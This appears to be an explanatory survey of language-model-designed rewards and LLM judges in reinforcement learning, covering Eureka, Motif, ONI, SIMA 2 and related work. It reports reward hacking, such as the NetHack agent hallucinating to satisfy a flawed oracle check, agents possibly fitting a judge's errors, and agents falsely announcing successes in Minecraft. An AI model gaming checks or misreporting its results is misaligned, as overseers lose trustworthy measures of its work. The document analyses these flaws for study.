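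In one round, the humanoid moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and described the contact as weak. It changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. In the code, it multiplied the reward for moving the box by the contact value of the hand with less contact, so pushing with one hand or the chest no longer earned that part of the reward.

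The benchmark's success check reported full success early in the search, so it would have given no reason to change anything. At that point, the policy's alignment score, which measures how closely a video follows the instruction, was only 0.30. Later rounds raised it to 0.68. Eureka's policy scored 0.28 on this task, and its humanoid threw the package to the target.

Over four humanoid tasks, Lee and colleagues' system averaged 0.70 for alignment, against 0.47 for Eureka running on the same language model. Its success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. The two were close on 12 shorter tabletop tasks with a robot arm, where Lee and colleagues' system scored 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, and Eureka scored 0.87 on both. The videos appear to account for most of the difference. In a test on one task from each group, adding video analysis to a Eureka-style search raised alignment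 from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the instruction into subtasks added only 0.02 to alignment but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0.

The weak point is the alignment score. GPT-4.1 rated each video from 1 to 5, and Lee and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. GPT-5, a related model from the same company, chose the policies, so a flaw that both models overlook would not lower the score. The thrown package is clear enough that a person would surely agree with the grade, but a difference between 0.70 and 0.47 needs human raters to be convincing.

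Because of its design, the system also produces conflicting rewards when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

### Searching without a given F

In Eureka, a person has to write F. For a new task, they have to decide what counts as success and find variables that measure it, which is part of the work Eureka was meant to save. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to have the language model write F as well.

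LEARN-Opt gets a description of the robot and the task in ordinary language, but no source code. After the first batch of policies has trained, the language model proposes a way to measure success, then writes code to compute the measure and rank the candidates by it. It does this three times, and the three judges vote on the best reward function in each round. The judges are ordinary programs, so they take almost no compute to run once written.

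Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write the code. They scored the results with their own formulas, which LEARN-Opt had not used. LEARN-Opt's best run was comparable to or better than Eureka's best. On the cabinet task, LEARN-Opt beat the simulator's default reward, while Eureka failed almost completely. Eureka had done very well on a cabinet task in 2023 with GPT-4 and twice as many candidates per round, so it seems to depend heavily on the model and the amount of search.

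However, each system's average reward function was worse than the simulator's default on all five tasks. Users would have to run the whole search several times and keep the best result, which requires a measure of success. Cardenoso and Caarls used their human-written formulas to pick the best runs, so their strongest results still depended on an F at the last step.

*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a Eureka-style search as a baseline. In this search, GPT-6 Astra also builds the simulated task, writes the program that evaluates policies, and compares the candidates, with two candidates in each of two rounds. The original Eureka evaluated policies with a formula that someone else had written, which could expose a reward based on a misreading of the task. When one model writes both the reward and the test, it can misread the task the same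 way in both, and the policy would then pass.

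## Motif: a reward learned from a language model's preferences in NetHack

Eureka's reward code needs numerical inputs, such as the position of a fingertip. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, uses short messages to describe much of what happens, such as "The door opens." and "You kill the newt!" Motif builds a reward from these messages. A language model picks the better message in each of about half a million pairs, and a small neural network learns from those choices to score messages. Anyone can run messages through the network to see which ones score highest.

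A NetHack player explores a dungeon newly generated for each game, fights monsters, finds food and tries to bring back an amulet from the lowest level. Klissarov and colleagues used a research version of the game with built-in tasks and rewards, including one task whose reward is the game's own score.

### From messages to a number

Motif has three phases and uses a language model only in the first. Klissarov and colleagues trained ordinary agents on the game score for a billion steps, saving about 10 million observations from their games along the way. They drew 500,000 random pairs of these observations and gave the messages in each pair to Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta. They prompted Llama to recall information about NetHack, compare the two messages, and answer 1, 2 or none. The default prompt also includes an instruction to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance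 by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

Llama doesn't see the screen or the actions that led to a message. In one example from the paper, it compares "It's solid stone." with a message about a staircase up and an orcish helm. It picks the second message because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. This reasoning is wrong because the staircase goes up, but the choice is sensible, and only the choice goes into the training data.

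In the second phase, a small network r learns to score the messages so that the scores predict Llama's choices:

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

With a reward of 2 for message a and 0 for message b, the predicted probability that Llama chooses a is 0.88. Training compares this prediction with Llama's actual choice. If Llama chose a, the error is −ln 0.88, about 0.13, and the rewards barely change. If Llama chose b, the error is about 2.1, and training pushes the two rewards towards each other. An answer of "none" counts as half a vote for each message, so equal rewards fit it best.

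Klissarov and colleagues then rescale the numbers and change them in two ways before any agent sees them. A message whose reward falls below the median earns zero. For the rest, they divide the reward by the cube of N, the number of times the message has appeared in the current game:

reward = r(message) / N³

A message with a reward of 2 gives the agent 2 the first time it appears, 0.25 the second time and 0.07 the third. Its total reward in one game can't exceed about 2.4, however often it repeats.

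The threshold removes noise from Llama's less reliable choices, but it also removes the penalties. The lowest-ranked messages include kicking a kitten and collapsing under a heavy load, which a designer might want to discourage. With the threshold, these messages get the same reward as an uneventful turn.

The division by N³ was necessary because, without it, agents got stuck in endless loops around objects they could not use. Llama's preferences favour armour and weapons, as a good player's would, but in the score task the agent has no action for using them.

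In the last phase, a policy trains on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It can train on Motif's reward alone or on a weighted sum:

total reward = α₁ × Motif's reward + α₂ × the game's reward

### Outscoring an agent trained on the score

The agent trained only on Motif's reward ended with a higher game score than the agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards did better still. Klissarov and colleagues ran ten training runs per method. They also tried several rewards for novelty, none of which raised the score much. Giving every message a reward of 1, with no language model involved, wasn't competitive either.

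Motif's agent outscored an agent trained directly on the game score. New dungeon levels and the gold found there raise the score quickly, so the score-trained agent rushed downstairs and met monsters it was too weak to fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Its reward also arrives earlier, because many of the highest-ranked messages are about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which earn no points but tend to come before things that do.

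Motif's default prompt includes a sentence naming the main ways to score, so its agent wasn't trained entirely without information about the score. When Klissarov and colleagues removed that sentence and left Llama to work out the goal, the agent still played well, though clearly less well than with the sentence included.

Llama's preferences also made Motif's agent less likely to kill its pet than the agent trained on score. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the player could have scored from. Neither agent was given any rules about pets. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for Motif's agent, though the second figure varied a great deal between runs (±25 percentage points).

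Three harder tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third dungeon level, reaching the fourth, or finding a character called the oracle. Agents trained on those rewards alone, or with a novelty bonus, made no progress. Motif made significant progress on the two level tasks even without the task's reward. It also succeeded on the oracle task, but in a different way.

### Steering the agent with one sentence

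In Motif, a person states the goal in the prompt, so Klissarov and colleagues changed the prompt and retrained. They wrote three instructions, each with a list of things never to prefer, and compared the resulting agents with one trained with a prompt that had no instruction. The figures come from five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Instruction to Llama | Change in the matching behaviour | Some messages that rose in the ranking |
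|---|---|---|
| Prefer agents that maximise their gold | 106% more gold (64% to 157%) | "You hear someone counting money." |
| Prefer agents that go down the dungeon | 17% more descents (9% to 26%) | "The door resists!", "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." |
| Prefer agents that engage in combat | 150% more kills (140% to 161%) | "You hit the newt.", "Really attack the little dog?" |

So one sentence in the prompt can shift a trained network's behavior in the intended direction. The effect on descents is small, perhaps because descending depends on finding stairs and a message about the full moon doesn't help with that. The combat agent's reward also moved the message about attacking the little dog, the player's own pet, up the ranking, because Llama followed the sentence and it made no exception for pets. Under the default prompt, attacks on pets were among the least preferred events.

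As with Voyager, editing a prompt can change Motif's goal. The change took effect at once in Voyager, but in Motif it requires half a million new judgments, a new reward network and a new training run before anyone can see the result.

### An oracle on the first level

The oracle lives deep in the dungeon, somewhere from the fifth level to the ninth. The task pays 50 points when the agent is next to it and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without learning from recorded human play. With Motif's reward added to the task's, the success rate rose to about 30%. (Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, retell the case and give 40%.)

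Klissarov and colleagues then watched the games and found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a fungus-like monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. During hallucination, NetHack draws monsters as other creatures chosen at random. The agent then looked for a monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. Eventually the monster would look like the oracle while next to the agent, and the task's check counted this as success.

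This is a long and fairly delicate sequence. The agent has to meet the right monster in a game with hundreds of kinds, win the fight, eat, find a second monster and then hold back, although Motif's reward usually encourages the opposite. With the weights in the paper, the oracle's 50 points counted as 500, while a message worth 2 on Motif's scale added 0.2 the first time it appeared. After a few successes, the reward from the hallucinated oracle therefore outweighed almost everything else.

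Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call what happened misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that separately lead to acceptable behaviour produce unacceptable behaviour when added together.

They also reworded Llama's prompt to call the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", ask Llama to comment on its uncertainty, and ask which message shows improvement towards the goal instead of progress towards it. A person would take the two prompts to mean the same thing, but with the new wording, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle.

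It's hard to say why. The new prompt changed some of Llama's choices, which changed the reward network, which changed what the agent learned first. The two prompts gave no significant difference on the score task, so testing them only there would have suggested they were interchangeable. Two prompts are also too few to tell how often rewording improves or worsens the result.

In an appendix, Klissarov and colleagues correct the success check so that the agent succeeds only if it stands by the oracle and isn't hallucinating. Motif still solved this version when they added its reward to the task reward, though with a lower success rate than before. With its own reward alone, Motif did only slightly better than the other methods. The researchers suggest that mentioning the oracle in the prompt would help, since the dungeon has two branches and the oracle is in only one of them.

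### The judge, the check and the sum

Llama made no identifiable mistake here. It only ranked messages and was never asked whether the agent had found the oracle, so it could not have produced a false positive. Its rankings look reasonable. The highest-ranked messages include several about killing monsters and two about whether to eat a corpse, which makes sense because characters can starve. Those preferences may have helped the agent learn the first half of the trick, although the paper doesn't test this.

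The false positive came from the environment's own oracle check, which tested what a nearby creature looked like instead of what it was. Eureka's F and the oracle check both read the state of a simulator, which makes them look more trustworthy than a language model's opinion. The game shows at the bottom of the screen when the player is hallucinating, and the corrected check uses this information.

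The flaw had always been present in the task, but no earlier agent could survive long enough to exploit it. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' guess that the language model's preferences made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. They conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of such exploits just because earlier methods never found one.

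The word "composition" therefore describes how the problem came to light better than it describes its source. Training on the oracle reward alone looked harmless only because the agent never earned that reward and so learned nothing from it. A stronger agent might have found the same trick without Motif. The combination of rewards still mattered, because rewording Motif's prompt changed whether the agent used the trick or reached the oracle, with the same faulty check.

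A more familiar problem with added rewards, described in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), is that adding a helper reward to a main reward can produce a policy that no longer satisfies the main reward. Bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) avoid this, but Motif's reward doesn't have that form. In the oracle task, however, the policy fully satisfied the main reward. Even with a bonus of that form, the agent would have received the same main reward for the hallucinated oracle as for the real one.

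Klissarov and colleagues compared Llama 2 judges with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the agent succeeded much more consistently on the oracle task with the largest. If those runs used the default prompt, as most of the experiments did, a good part of that improvement was in the agent's ability to hallucinate an oracle. Larger judges also helped on the task of reaching the third level, where no such trick is known, so the benefit of a larger judge is probably real.

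### ONI: learning the reward during training

Motif's first phase needs a varied collection of games, which Klissarov and colleagues got by training agents on the score for a billion steps. This approach doesn't work for tasks without a usable reward. Labelling the pairs also takes days of computing before policy training can start.

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes the first phase. In its system, ONI, the policy starts playing at once and sends the newest game messages to a language model on a separate machine. The language model's answers train a reward model while the policy learns from it. The game runs at up to 30,000 steps per second, too fast for the language model to label more than 0.04% of observations. That still comes to roughly 810,000 messages over a run of 2 billion steps, which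 takes about 20 hours.

Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of reward. The simplest is a lookup table of messages that the language model has marked as helpful or not, with no reward for unmarked messages. The second is a network trained to predict those marks, which can also score similar messages. The third is learned from comparisons, as in Motif. The network that predicts the marks matched Motif on every task except the oracle, without Motif's extra billion steps, and learning from comparisons brought no significant gain over it. This weakens the case for learning from preferences, at least in the early part of the game, where a few common messages account for most of the progress.

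With the newer Llama 3.1, Motif worked about as well with an 8-billion-parameter judge as with a 70-billion-parameter one, so Zheng and colleagues used the smaller model. A network kept its performance when they discarded 99% of the labels, while the lookup table did much worse.

The comparison with a much simpler method is more troubling for the whole approach. This method uses no language model during training. It averages the word vectors in each message and in the goal sentence, then rewards the agent when the two averages are similar, again dividing the reward by N³. It performed nearly as well as Motif and ONI on the standard tasks. Without the division, it failed completely on the three tasks Zheng and colleagues tested. So on these tasks, much of the performance comes from reducing the reward for repeated messages, and a rough measure of which words are good may account for much of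 the rest.

The language model mattered when the goals became more specific. Zheng and colleagues trained some agents to collect gold without killing monsters and others to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two goal sentences share most of their words, and the crude method produced two nearly identical agents, while ONI produced one that went after gold and one that fought monsters.

When Zheng and colleagues gave every distinct message the same chance of appearing in a comparison, the version that learns from comparisons failed to learn at all. They suspect the reward model had too little data on the blank message, which the agent gets most of the time but which was then only one of about 70,000 candidates.

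ONI's judge labels messages from games the current policy is playing, so in principle it can respond to new behaviour. But it reads each message without context and never labels the same message twice, so a message gets the same reward whether the agent triggers it by a trick or legitimately. Zheng and colleagues knew about the hallucinated oracle and kept the task for completeness, so their success rates on it don't show which agents found the real oracle.

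### MaestroMotif: one reward per skill

A single reward works poorly for a task like "find a shop, sell something, then survive". *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into five skills, each with its own reward learned from Llama 3.1 70B's preferences. The Discoverer explores a level and stays alive, the Descender and Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed. People chose the skills and described them in ordinary language.

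Llama couldn't distinguish the skills using game messages alone, so the team added the dungeon level, the character's experience level, and information on how the state had changed over the last 100 steps. The judge then had some knowledge of the earlier state, which Voyager's judge lacked.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes the code that decides when a skill may start, when it stops and which comes next. Given a sentence describing a new task, it writes new switching code, and the skills need no further training. The other learning methods in the table below trained separately on each task.

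| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Training on the task's reward plus the score | Language model choosing the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi, the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers (average number) | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the Delphi row, Motif reaches the oracle's level 2% of the time, compared with 30% success on the 2023 oracle task. The two tests differ, since this version of Motif trained without any reward from the game, but a lower rate is what one would expect if most of the 2023 successes were hallucinations.

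MaestroMotif was also the only method to succeed at any of three multi-step tasks. In one, the agent must move between the first three levels until it has at least 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then try to quit the game. MaestroMotif succeeded 24.8% of the time on that task and 7% to 8% on the other two.

The comparison favours MaestroMotif in that its designers picked skills that suit the tests, so the Merchant was bound to do well at trading. The results still show that preferences can train a narrow skill that they can't train as part of a long task. The skills had to train together in the same games, because most never learned when each trained in separate games. A Merchant that starts on the first level, for example, seldom gets near a shop. In shared games, the Descender could take it to one, so it had a chance to learn.

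By contrast, a NetHack agent in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) has low-level skills written as code, and a language model chooses between them during the game.

### Judging, playing and looking

In 2023, Llama 2 was better at judging NetHack than at playing it, and it made no progress when Klissarov and colleagues had it choose the actions itself. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways to get a reward from a language model on web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm: preferences, direct scores, reward code, and the similarity between a situation and a description of the goal. Only preferences produced a useful reward in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse on harder tasks such as NetHack. The success of reward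 code depended on whether the program could read the right variables, as it does in Eureka.

GPT-4o, acting directly, matched the preference-trained agents only on the web tasks. This may be partly because models did poorly when asked which of two candidate observations actually followed an action.

Newer language models can play NetHack themselves. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 plays through typed commands and keeps tools and rules that it improves with experience. In an early game, it dug down to the eleventh level with a beginner's character, prayed at the wrong time and died with a score of 576. Prayer heals a player only if they are in serious trouble and have not prayed too recently, and the agent had skipped its own check for these conditions. In a later game, it waited until the check allowed a prayer and scored 25,822, although later agents still sometimes skip the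 check and die.

That removes one of the two reasons for using a language model only as a judge, but the other, compute, still applies. ONI's policies took 2 billion steps to train, and a language model could label only one step in 2,500. A small trained network needs far less compute to run for that many steps.

Motif's other limitation is that it needs a game that describes events in text. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) use images instead. GPT-4 compares pairs of images from the agent's early exploration and picks the more interesting one in each pair, and a network learns a reward from these choices, as in Motif. The researchers tested the method on small NetHack-style puzzles and on a simulated robot arm at a desk. The reward peaked when the agent did things such as picking up a key or opening a drawer, although no prompt named a task.

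Without messages to count, SENSEI can't divide by N³. Instead, it adds a bonus for situations whose outcome the agent can't yet predict, and increases that bonus once the agent has reached something interesting. This rewards the agent first for going to the key and then for trying things with it. Objects on the desk can hide each other from a single camera, so GPT-4 received images from two angles, while the agent had only one.

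## SIMA 2: training a game-playing agent on Gemini's scores

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses a judge throughout a whole stage of training, whereas Motif used its language model only before policy training began. A Gemini model scores videos of the agent's attempts, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. These scores are its only reward at this stage and provide most of the evidence that it improved.

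### A player that sees only the screen

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, that Google DeepMind trained further on 3D games. It receives an instruction and a stream of video frames and writes text in a fixed format, which ordinary software turns into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning or reply to the user. Unlike Voyager, whose models read the inventory as text, SIMA 2 has no access to the game's internal data.

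Most of SIMA 2's training data is recorded human play. In some recordings, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so the instruction came before the action instead of describing it afterwards. Gemini Pro then wrote reasoning and dialogue for a smaller set of good examples.

Standard Gemini models play these games poorly. On the automatically checked tasks in the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Julian Togelius of New York University, quoted in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode". With its extra training, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. Gemini therefore judges SIMA 2 on tasks that standard Gemini models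 can hardly do themselves, just as Llama in Motif judged play it could hardly manage itself.

### Checked tasks first, Gemini's scores later

SIMA 2 went through two stages of training with rewards. The first was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, each made up of a saved game state, an instruction and a verification function. Google's contractors explored from random game states and suggested things to do there. The SIMA Team found more tasks by running the verification functions over recordings of human play and, wherever a function detected a success, pairing that goal with a nearby game state. The team then dropped any task that a person couldn't finish within the time limit.

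The agent earned reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the game. Some tasks gave extra reward to make the agent follow instructions more closely. This stage used only the ten training environments. The team left out several games, including Minecraft and ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village and gives the villagers jobs.

In the second stage, called self-improvement, Gemini's scores replace the verification functions. The agent can then practise in a game absent from both its human recordings and its earlier reinforcement learning.

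### The self-improvement loop

The loop uses three Gemini-based models: a task setter, the agent and a judge.

1. The task setter gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from the current game state, such as "Gather the berries".
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The judge rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100 using a written rubric. The rubric covers several things, including whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
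4. The attempt and its score go into a bank of experience, and the next version of the agent trains on it.

The penalty for unnecessary actions matters because many game tasks are easy to complete by accident. An agent that opens every menu will eventually open the right one, and a judge that scored only completion would give it full marks. But combining completion and efficiency in one score makes the score harder to interpret. An agent might score 45 either for gathering the berries after a long detour or for walking straight to the bush without gathering any.

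The task setter resembles Voyager's task proposer, but it can also change the task while the agent plays. It can also use the judge's scores to find the agent's weak skills and assign more practice on them. The agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from those in its training games, but learned to use it after the task setter focused on it.

With this arrangement, the judge's errors can also affect which tasks the agent practises. If the judge scored failed attempts at crafting as successes, the task setter would assume the agent could already craft and move on, while if it missed successes, the agent would keep practising something it could already do. The SIMA Team reports neither problem.

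### Fitting the rubric to human preferences

The team calibrated the rubric on pairs of videos that people had already compared. A rater watches two attempts at the same instruction and picks the better one, which the rubric should also score higher. If it doesn't, something in its wording is wrong. The team adjusted the prompt until the scores matched people's choices on a small set of attempts.

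Motif also relied on preferences, but it trained a network on half a million choices made by a language model. For SIMA 2, people made the choices, which only shaped the wording of a prompt. This takes far fewer comparisons because Gemini can already follow a rubric.

However, pairs can only show whether the rubric puts attempts in the right order. Suppose one rubric gives two failed attempts 30 and 45 points, and a more generous one gives them 55 and 70. Both rank the pair the same way, but under the generous rubric both failures count as successes because they pass the 50-point threshold. People's yes-or-no verdicts on single videos could settle which attempts should pass it. The SIMA Team collected such verdicts, but it mentions only the pairs when describing how it arrived at the rubric.

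The team chose ASKA, which has been available only since June 2024, partly because it would be entirely new to Gemini. That makes it a good test of the agent, but it also means the judge had to recognise rain collectors and workshop huts in a game it had hardly seen. A rubric that produces scores matching human judgments on Valheim, a game from the agent's training, might not do so on ASKA.

### Missing details

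The SIMA Team doesn't report the judge's false positive rate, its false negative rate or how often it agrees with people after calibration. It also doesn't give the text of the rubric, the number of pairs or the size of the Gemini model used as the judge.

The paper also doesn't specify the update method, describing it only as training on the scored experience, which could mean several things. The simplest method would be to keep the attempts that scored 50 or more and train the agent to imitate them. An attempt with 49 points would be discarded, while a failure wrongly given 50 would count as much as an attempt with 100. Alternatively, the training could weight each attempt by its score, so that a false positive of 55 would count about half as much as a perfect attempt. But a failure with 30 points would still train the agent slightly towards repeating it, unless the method first subtracted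 an average score.

According to the SIMA Team's announcement, later generations of the agent train on the bank of experience, and the process helps with tasks the agent previously failed. If old attempts stay in the bank, a false positive from an early round could affect several generations.

### Scores in ASKA and in generated worlds

The team first ran the loop in ASKA without the task setter, on a fixed set of tasks such as "Extinguish the campfire", "Go closer to the rain collector" and "Open the workshop hut menu". Before this training, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score was also higher than that of people with at least several hours of experience in ASKA, whose attempts the same judge scored.

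Next, the team ran the full loop with the task setter, prompting it to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering, crafting and building. People then tested the resulting agent by giving it instructions and trying to take it through the game's technology tree, in which each tool or building makes the next one possible. It got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

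The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates 3D worlds a player can walk through in real time. SIMA 2 practised tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and the team then tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. Most of these tasks involve finding the way to something, so they test a narrow part of what the agent does in ASKA.

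The gain in natural scenes shows that the agent didn't just memorise the streets it had practised in, but the same judge scored both sets, so the gain doesn't show that the judge was right. A habit that earns undeserved points in a city, such as stopping in front of anything red, could earn them in a forest too. Checking the judge's scores with a program would be hard, because a world made by a video-generating model has no inventory or list of objects to read.

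*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduces a successor that has sound and better physics and can be steered by Gemini models. If the experiment were repeated with that system, Gemini could contribute to the world as well as to the tasks, the playing and the scoring.

### When the judge also measures the gain

Except for the run through the technology tree, every result of the self-improvement loop is a score from Gemini, whose scores the agent also trained on. A rising score could therefore mean that the agent is getting better at the tasks, or that it is getting better at producing failures that Gemini mistakenly scores as successes.

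Let s be the agent's true success rate, h the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it passes. The success rate according to the judge is then

p = h × s + f × (1 − s)

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that the judge always passes 90% of real successes.

| Situation | True success rate (s) | Failures the judge passes (f) | Success rate according to the judge (p) |
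|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| After training, if the agent learned the tasks | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| After training, if the agent learned what the judge passes | 20% | 90% | 90% |

The judge's figures are identical in the last two rows. Measuring f before training wouldn't settle the matter either, because training can change which failures the agent produces. A judge that passes one in ten of an agent's failures before training may pass nearly all of them once the agent has trained on the judge's scores.

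The last row is an extreme case, and SIMA 2 is probably much closer to the row above it. The SIMA Team shows the agent finding a rain collector and putting out a campfire, which it couldn't do before. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the comparison with people is the weakest part of the evidence. The human players weren't trying to satisfy the rubric and may have lost points for looking around or hesitating. The agent trained on that rubric and those same tasks, so a higher average than the human players' shows that it fits the rubric better, but not necessarily that it plays better.

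The team could test this with the programmatic checks it had written for ASKA, but it reports no results from them for the self-improved agent. It used the checks to compare SIMA 1 with SIMA 2 before self-improvement, and SIMA 2 did better by more than 10 percentage points. On a representative subset of these tasks, people new to ASKA succeeded about 32% of the time on their first attempts.

The shelter is therefore the best evidence, because a generous score from Gemini can't make one appear in ASKA. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since building a shelter takes several steps in the right order and requires a crafting menu that the agent couldn't use at first. The original SIMA 2 didn't get nearly as far, so the extra training must have taught the agent something real about ASKA.

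The run is only a demonstration, and the team doesn't say how many times it tried or how much the results varied. People chose each instruction, and a person who knows the game can steer an agent around its weaknesses, perhaps without meaning to. The run tests whether the agent can carry out instructions in ASKA, not whether it can plan the steps to a shelter itself. The team says SIMA 2 still has difficulty with long tasks that need several steps of reasoning and goal verification.

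All three models in the loop also belong to the Gemini family, so the agent and the judge might both mistake another barrel for a rain collector, and nobody would notice the error from the scores.

### A robot that learns from its own estimate of progress

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method and gives the update in full. The method starts with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trains it on recorded demonstrations to choose the action the demonstrator took and to predict d(o, g), the number of steps remaining until the goal. Here o is what the cameras show and g is the instruction.

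A frozen copy of the model then acts as the judge while the policy practises. The reward for a step is the drop in predicted steps:

r = d(o_t, g) − d(o_t+1, g)

If the prediction falls from 30 steps to 27, the reward is 3. If the robot drops the part it is holding and the prediction jumps from 27 to 60, the reward is −33. The attempt ends as a success when the prediction is very small.

For each action, the method adds up the rewards that follow, with each later reward counting for 0.9 times as much as the one before. This gives the return R. The policy then trains to minimise

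−0.05 × R × log p(a | o, g)

where p is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. A positive R makes the action more likely next time, and a negative R makes it less likely. For a robot that gets one step closer with every step it takes, R is about 10, so the weight on each action is about 0.5. A robot that progresses twice as fast gets a weight of about 1.

This reward is like the safe kind of bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ equal to minus the predicted steps remaining, except that it doesn't multiply Φ(s′) by γ. With γ at 0.9, the reward equals the safe bonus minus a tenth of the predicted steps still to go. The agent gets no other reward, so that second part is the real objective. The best policy quickly reaches situations where the model predicts few remaining steps, so the method depends on those predictions being right.

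In one simulated setting, practice that added 10% to the robot time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. On real robot arms that push blocks around a table, roughly 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from about 62% to about 87%. One person watched three or four robots and stepped in only to reset them, for example when a block fell off the table. The robots then practised pushing a banana, which neither the policy nor the judge had seen on the table before, and their success rate rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours. They learned to push it at the middle or the tips so that it didn't spin.

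The operators gave no success labels, and on the real robots an attempt counted as successful when the model predicted success. If the reported success rates also came from these predictions, they have the same problem as SIMA 2's scores. The simulated results are more reliable because a simulator can provide the ground truth.

Ghasemipour and colleagues' judge also had limits. In one simulated task, a robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end. The researchers had to add a bonus that the simulator gave when the peg was fully inserted. A judge that watches videos of ASKA would likewise be unable to confirm anything that never appears on the screen.

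They also found that practice beyond a certain point could lower the success rate, even though the policy was still training on the same reward. Detecting such a peak requires a measure of success that is separate from the reward. The SIMA Team's curves for ASKA rise steadily, but they would show a decline only if Gemini's scores reflected it.

### The same kind of loop with independent checks

Research since SIMA 2 has split in two directions, which *AdaRSI* (2026) describes as improving the tools around a frozen model and training the model that acts. SIMA 2 takes the training approach, but Google DeepMind's most striking game result of 2026 came from improving the tools around a frozen model.

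*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents with one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents wrote short programs, as Voyager did, and read the text the programs returned. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths, without any training on gameplay. Their task was easier than SIMA 2's in one respect, because the programs could read the player's position and inventory directly.

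The game server logged the dragon's defeat, so the win didn't depend on a model's score. Some of the agents' own reports were wrong. One agent's program announced a success that hadn't happened, and the agent retracted it two minutes later. One second after burning to death, another agent reported that it was returning with twelve units of blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction. Nobody was training the agents, so these errors couldn't affect their weights.

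*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ten Game Boy games from five series, tests SIMA 2's idea more closely. Agents may practise only in the first game of each series, and they get no demonstrations or game rewards. Programs then check their success on 500 human-written tasks by comparing screen images.

In one of the methods tested, a model proposes a task based on what it sees on the screen, attempts it and judges the result itself. If it judges the attempt successful, it tries again from a starting point changed by a few random button presses. Attempts that it judges successful a second time become training data, and a new version of the model learns to imitate them.

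The average success rate fell from 40.7% to 22.6%, and the rate in Pokémon Crystal fell from 36% to 4%. The losses were larger in games where the agent hadn't practised, which suggests that it had adapted too closely to the games where it had. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the losses were so large because of errors in judging whether practice tasks were complete.

This isn't a replication of SIMA 2, because it used a smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, had no rubric calibrated to human preferences, and started without SIMA 2's large collection of human play. Misjudged attempts may also not be the only cause of the agent's decline. Training a model on a narrow set of actions can damage abilities it had before, and the SIMA Team mixed ordinary Gemini training data into its first stage to prevent that. But the result shows that a loop of this kind can make an agent much worse while its own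 judge keeps approving the attempts it learns from.

It would be hard to tell which of those approvals were mistaken, because the model generated its own practice tasks and the benchmark has completion checks only for the 500 tasks that people wrote.

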